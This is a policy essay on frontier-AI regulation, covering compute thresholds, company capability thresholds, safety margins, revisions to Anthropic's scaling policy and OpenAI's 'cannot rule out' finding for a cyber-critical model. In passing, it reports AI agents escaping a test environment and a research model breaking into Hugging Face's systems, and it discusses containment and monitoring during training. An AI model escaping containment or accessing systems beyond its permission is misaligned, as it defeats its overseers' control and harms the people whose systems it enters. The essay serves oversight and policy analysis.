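Training the larger model on all 15 trillion tokens from the start would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European line. The expanded model may be somewhat worse, but if it is nearly as good, the developer has stayed under the line without hiding anything. If the rules also let the developer treat the expanded version as a new model and count only the last stage, the counted total falls to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

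Reinforcement learning makes the count harder still, because most of the compute goes to generating attempts. Suppose a model with 10^11 parameters generates 10^14 tokens of attempts and then learns from the best tenth. Generating them takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and learning from the best tenth takes 6 × 10^24. This stage alone crosses the European line of 10^25 FLOP only if generating the attempts counts as training.

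Legislators could hardly add run-time compute to the total, because nobody knows in advance how long each customer will let the model work. The more practical remedy is a rule that requires testing models with large amounts of run-time compute, which would not change how compute is counted.

### Training across many sites

Spreading the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run over many sites changes how easily anyone can find the run and who is responsible for it, but not how much compute it counts as using.

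Distance slows training because the chips must repeatedly synchronise the model's parameters. In the ordinary method, each machine processes its own share of the data and exchanges updates with the others after every step. For a model with 10^11 parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while a step in a data centre may take seconds. Developers of decentralised training therefore have each site run hundreds of steps before combining its results with the others, and they compress what they send. The model may learn slightly less from each operation, but the chips are no longer idle nearly all the time.

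By late 2024 the company Prime Intellect had trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on several continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European line. Training across distant sites was therefore a bigger problem for low limits such as MIRI's than for the laws now in force.

The revoked American order had a gap in its definition of a reportable computing cluster. Besides setting a threshold for models, it required companies to report any group of machines in a single data centre that had fast enough connections and could perform 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. Companies would not have had to report two sites with 60,000 H100s each. The model threshold would still have covered a training run across both sites if it used more than 10^26 FLOP, but the government would have relied on the developer to report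 it.

It is also hard to assign responsibility when a thousand volunteers each lend some chips, because none of them has trained a frontier model alone. The FRONTIER Act covers this fairly well, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has trained such a model "or initiated the training". It also adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting into subsidiaries. Neither provision helps if the organiser is anonymous or abroad.

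### Who may move the line?

Leading models use more compute every year, so a compute line meant to cover only those models must rise. But if the line is meant to cover dangerous models, it must fall, because better methods let smaller models do more.

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law. California's technology department must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. Anthropic's framework proposes a review at least once a year, with advice from companies, researchers and the public.

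Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to set the line where it best captures catastrophic risk, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, and review it at least every two years. But the Under Secretary could only raise the line, which undermines that requirement. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take less than 3 × 10^24 two years later, and the Under Secretary could not lower the line in response.

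thezvi describes an early criticism of the bill that because the regulator could move the thresholds, a hostile official could use them against open-weight models. The July text addresses this by letting an official release developers from the rules but not bring smaller ones in. This gives companies certainty, but Congress would have to act again if a smaller model turned out to be dangerous.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

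Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, moved further away from compute. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the pace of development.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a proposal under which risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the tests, with the same kind of access as employees. States could add stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for the harm they caused.

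Including internal use fills a serious gap. In June Amodei proposed blocking the deployment of unsafe models, but a rule that begins at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, where most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not released.

The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, and has also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead. He therefore wants a law, which would delay all of these companies equally. They could still lose ground to developers abroad, so he also asks for tighter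 controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

Under the last principle, the government could stop a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Of the principles, this one is the furthest from current law, which doesn't stop anyone from training a model, and it isn't in Anthropic's draft bill. Cimino said some of the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into legal language.

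Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that two critics in Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to go further and have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As their supporters describe them, both proposals would limit what AI can do, and a developer could not tell from them how large a training run is allowed.

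To apply such a limit, someone has to test the model throughout training, decide which results are too dangerous, and judge whether the safeguards are still adequate. For now, AI companies mostly make those decisions themselves, using thresholds they set.

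## Do companies' capability thresholds leave a safe margin?

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable without further safeguards. Companies were increasingly basing such thresholds on models' capabilities, but Koessler and colleagues wrote that year that it was unclear whether this kept the risk acceptably low.

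Under a capability threshold, a company is meant to name a dangerous ability, such as helping a science graduate make a known biological weapon, and then test new models for signs of it. If it finds them, it strengthens its safeguards against misuse and theft. The tests have to detect these signs before a model has the ability, because a model that has it can already do damage. A thief may copy the model's weights, or the model may get out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The safety margin is the distance between the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards and the level that is dangerous.

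### What a margin must cover

A company has to allow for four things when it sets the margin. The model can probably do more than the test showed (the elicitation gap). The model or its successor will become more capable before the next test. After release, people will find better prompts and tools and may fine-tune the model. The measurement is also uncertain, because a test has a limited number of tasks and they may not resemble the harmful work.

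If each of these is a multiple of effective compute, the margin M is their product:

M = E × G × I × U

Suppose the test misses a factor of 2 (the elicitation gap, E), effective compute grows fourfold before the next test (G), users later find improvements worth a factor of 5 (I), and the measurement may be off by a factor of 1.5 (U). M is then 60, so the threshold would have to be set at one-sixtieth of the effective compute at which the model becomes dangerous. These values are illustrative, although most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. Multiplying them is also pessimistic, since the worst cases for all four factors will rarely occur in the same model.

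This margin is enough for a company that stops training when its model reaches the threshold, but if the company continues training, the margin must also leave time to build the safeguards.

How long a margin lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold, slightly faster than Heim and Koessler's estimate, and efficiency improves three- to sixfold. Effective compute then grows 15- to 30-fold a year, and an M-fold margin lasts ln(M)/ln(15) years at the slower rate and ln(M)/ln(30) years at the faster.

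| Margin in effective compute | Lasts, at 15-fold growth a year | Lasts, at 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 60 times | 18 months | 14 months |

These are averages, but effective compute rises in jumps because developers train a new model only every few months. A single large training run can use up a fourfold margin.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

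In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) aimed to design tests that would give warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. It planned to run the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Let T be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, with the alarm set at T/6. In the worst case, a model is just below T/6 at one test and has reached 4T/6, or two thirds of T, by the next. Effective compute can then still grow by a factor of 1.5 before reaching T, which allows training to continue while staff run the tests. If the training run took 60 days to get that far, it would reach T 30 days later at the same speed.

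This scheme would fail if the elicitation gap were fivefold. A model that tested at 4T/6 would actually be at 20T/6, more than three times the dangerous level. Anthropic partly allowed for this by counting a model as dangerous if post-training that cost less than 1% as much as its training could make it dangerous, but this covered only the techniques Anthropic knew about at the time.

A year later, the company reviewed how well it had followed the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, out of some tests. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

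Running the tests three days late hardly mattered, since effective compute grows by less than 3% in that time even at the faster rate above. The missing techniques could have mattered much more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that step-by-step reasoning improved results on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would. A gain that large would use up the whole buffer, though they found smaller gains in newer models.

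Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Instead, it would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The new rule is stricter in that an inconclusive test now triggers safeguards, but it is vaguer because nobody outside the company can tell how far below the threshold a model must be.

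| Version | When Anthropic assesses a model | Stated margin | If the safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Sixfold | Pause training |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | After a fourfold rise, or six months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | "Sufficiently far" below the threshold | Use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights |
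| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | In a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | A reasoned argument about risk | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

Anthropic kept the fourfold and six-month triggers in version 2.2. It intended the longer calendar interval to give staff time for better tests, because the three-month deadline had led them to put frequency ahead of quality. This is a trade-off because more frequent tests reduce G, while more careful ones reduce E and U.

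### High, Critical and early warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels for each kind of danger. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

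Reaching the High level can therefore serve as a warning that a model may reach Critical next. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It runs "early-warning" tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

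All three companies therefore accept that they should act before a model is dangerous. Whether they act early enough depends on the gap between the capability level that triggers action and the level at which a model becomes dangerous. They can't measure that gap without knowing the dangerous level.

### "Cannot rule out"

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and applied the safeguards for that level, although it had not established that the model was that capable. The system card, the safety document published with the model, described this as a precaution.

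An OpenAI model reached the next level, Critical, within seven months. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model had done so well in preliminary tests. On 1 September, after gathering more evidence, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold when given the right tools and access. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed at that level.

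At the growth rates above, effective compute grows five- to sevenfold in seven months, so Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would have lasted about as long as the time between OpenAI's two levels. The comparison is rough because a model's cyber ability can grow faster or slower than its effective compute.

The finding had practical consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Axios reported that month that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. When Astra came out, OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards might mistake legitimate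 work for misuse and block it, even work unrelated to security.

OpenAI therefore had a few weeks to act before the release. The margin was much thinner during development. The framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, but by 7 August Astra was already so capable that OpenAI could not rule out that it was Critical. A firm finding came 25 days later. OpenAI may have used strong safeguards before 7 August, but it had not yet concluded that its framework might require them.

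OpenAI also had little time to prepare. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the April 2025 revision, said the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capability. It also said the framework set no standard for how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case for the thresholds. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical at the time, so its rule about safeguards during development did not apply. A larger margin below Critical might have helped, as might a rule that considered what the agents could access and how they tended to behave.

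### When the tests run out

A company can say how far a model is from a threshold only if its tests still distinguish between models at that level. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, is the best-known example of a measure that no longer does so reliably. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. (METR made a correction in March that lowered recent values by up to 20%.)

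By May, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours could not be measured reliably with its current tasks. In June it gave three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 14 to 18 months of progress if horizons double every three to four months, as estimates from 2026 suggest. A company with a threshold of 40 hours, one working week, could have used the first reading to argue that Sol was well below it, or the second to argue that Sol had crossed it.

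A simple model shows how a test can become so uninformative. Suppose the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the longest tasks in the test take 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them, then:

h = 16 × 4^(1/β)

That is 32 hours if β is 2, 64 hours if β is 1 and 256 hours if β is 0.5. The same score on the longest tasks is therefore consistent with horizons that differ by a factor of eight. To find out which is right, a tester would need longer tasks, on which the model fails more often. These are expensive to create, because someone has to estimate how long each takes a skilled person. (METR's three readings may differ for other reasons.)

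Tests for biological risk have a different problem. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3 of the policy says that its models now pass most of its quick tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity", and laboratory trials have been too slow to resolve it.

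Anthropic currently treats Claude Opus 5.5 as past CB-1, its threshold for helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, but short of CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. The first judgement is cautious, since an error there would only inconvenience some customers. The second is riskier, because if the model has in fact crossed CB-2, a well-funded team may have help that its safeguards were not designed to withhold. Testing for CB-2 directly would mean running a project to develop a novel weapon, which nobody should do, to see whether the model can replace one of a few hundred leading specialists.

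Anthropic increasingly relies on judgement to assess its models' research ability. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### Did companies move the lines?

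According to a picture caption in The Business Times' opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The caption gives no source for the count, but Anthropic has published its old policies alongside the new ones, so anyone can check what it changed.

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could complete half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint that would only prompt more tests, because it no longer thought such abilities justified the safeguards. It first activated the safeguards in May 2025. That month, it also stopped requiring them to prevent theft of a model's weights by employees with access to the systems that process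 them. It argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting past a model's restrictions, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft.

The change to the research threshold is the most troubling, because of its timing. Version 3 removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. The new threshold is much higher. In the current version, Anthropic counts it as crossed if models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research.

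Anthropic can reply that it still addresses the risk. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6. Version 3 also added a threshold for misaligned systems that requires only moderate autonomy. Outsiders may well learn more from these reports than they would have from the old threshold. But if a company can replace a threshold when it can no longer show that a model is below it, the original margin gave less protection than it seemed to.

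Version 3 also dropped the original pledge to pause. In the first policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It now promises to delay a model that passes the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are not yet as strong. It says it may also pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so. Its main argument is that if one company stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

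Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defends the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is only partly true of the first version, whose exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

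Williams and Freund were at first rather critical of version 3 but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also report an argument for the change, which is that Anthropic may declare a threshold crossed earlier if it is less afraid of the consequences. Under the old policy, such a declaration could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to make it.

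Under Anthropic's first policy, a warning only had to come before the danger, because the company would then stop training and build the safeguards. A company that keeps training needs the warning earlier, with enough time to build the safeguards before the danger arrives. Some of those safeguards are beyond what any single company can build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

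### Is caution a margin?

Defenders of the companies can argue that classifying models as a precaution provides a safety margin. OpenAI applied its High safeguards before it had proof that a model needed them, and Anthropic took the same precaution for biological weapons in May 2025. The trial with 153 novices suggests that this left some margin in biology, although the trial could have missed a moderate effect and did not test what experts could do with the models.

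This defence is weaker for cybersecurity, where less than a month passed between suspicion and confirmation. A rule to act when danger cannot be ruled out gives a margin only if the tests become inconclusive well before a model is dangerous. In biology they did, because the written tests happened to be easy. Nobody chose the size of that margin, and a company could shrink it by improving its tests, because better tests would let it rule out danger for longer.

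The rule also doesn't help with dangers that a company wrongly believes it has ruled out. Under Anthropic's first policy, if the company discovered that a released model could in fact pass the danger tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. The post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the corresponding rule in version 2 as slightly worse.

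The companies' caution has therefore reduced risk, but it doesn't show that their margins are safe. To show that, a company would have to state in advance how much growth, hidden ability and error its margin covers, then test old models with newer techniques to check whether the margin was large enough. Anthropic came closest to the first step in 2023 and gave it up because it could not measure the margin. That was honest, but the growth and hidden ability the margin was meant to cover remain.

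### Who checks the companies?

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic must have an outsider review the substance of a report only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Williams and Freund object that these conditions are narrow and that the company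 is still in effect "grading its own homework".

Laws put some pressure on companies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it still defines serious risks using its own Preparedness Framework. California requires companies to have safety frameworks but lets them choose their own thresholds. Audits in Illinois can show whether a company has broken its own policy, but not whether that policy is too weak.

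METR and AISI provide the most independent evidence about what models can do. They have often published results that companies would find uncomfortable, but neither can stop a release. Like the companies, they don't have enough difficult tests.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Before the company made its decision, they could see whether a test left out an obvious technique or a threshold changed just as a model approached it. But both commitments are voluntary, and either company could withdraw its own, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.
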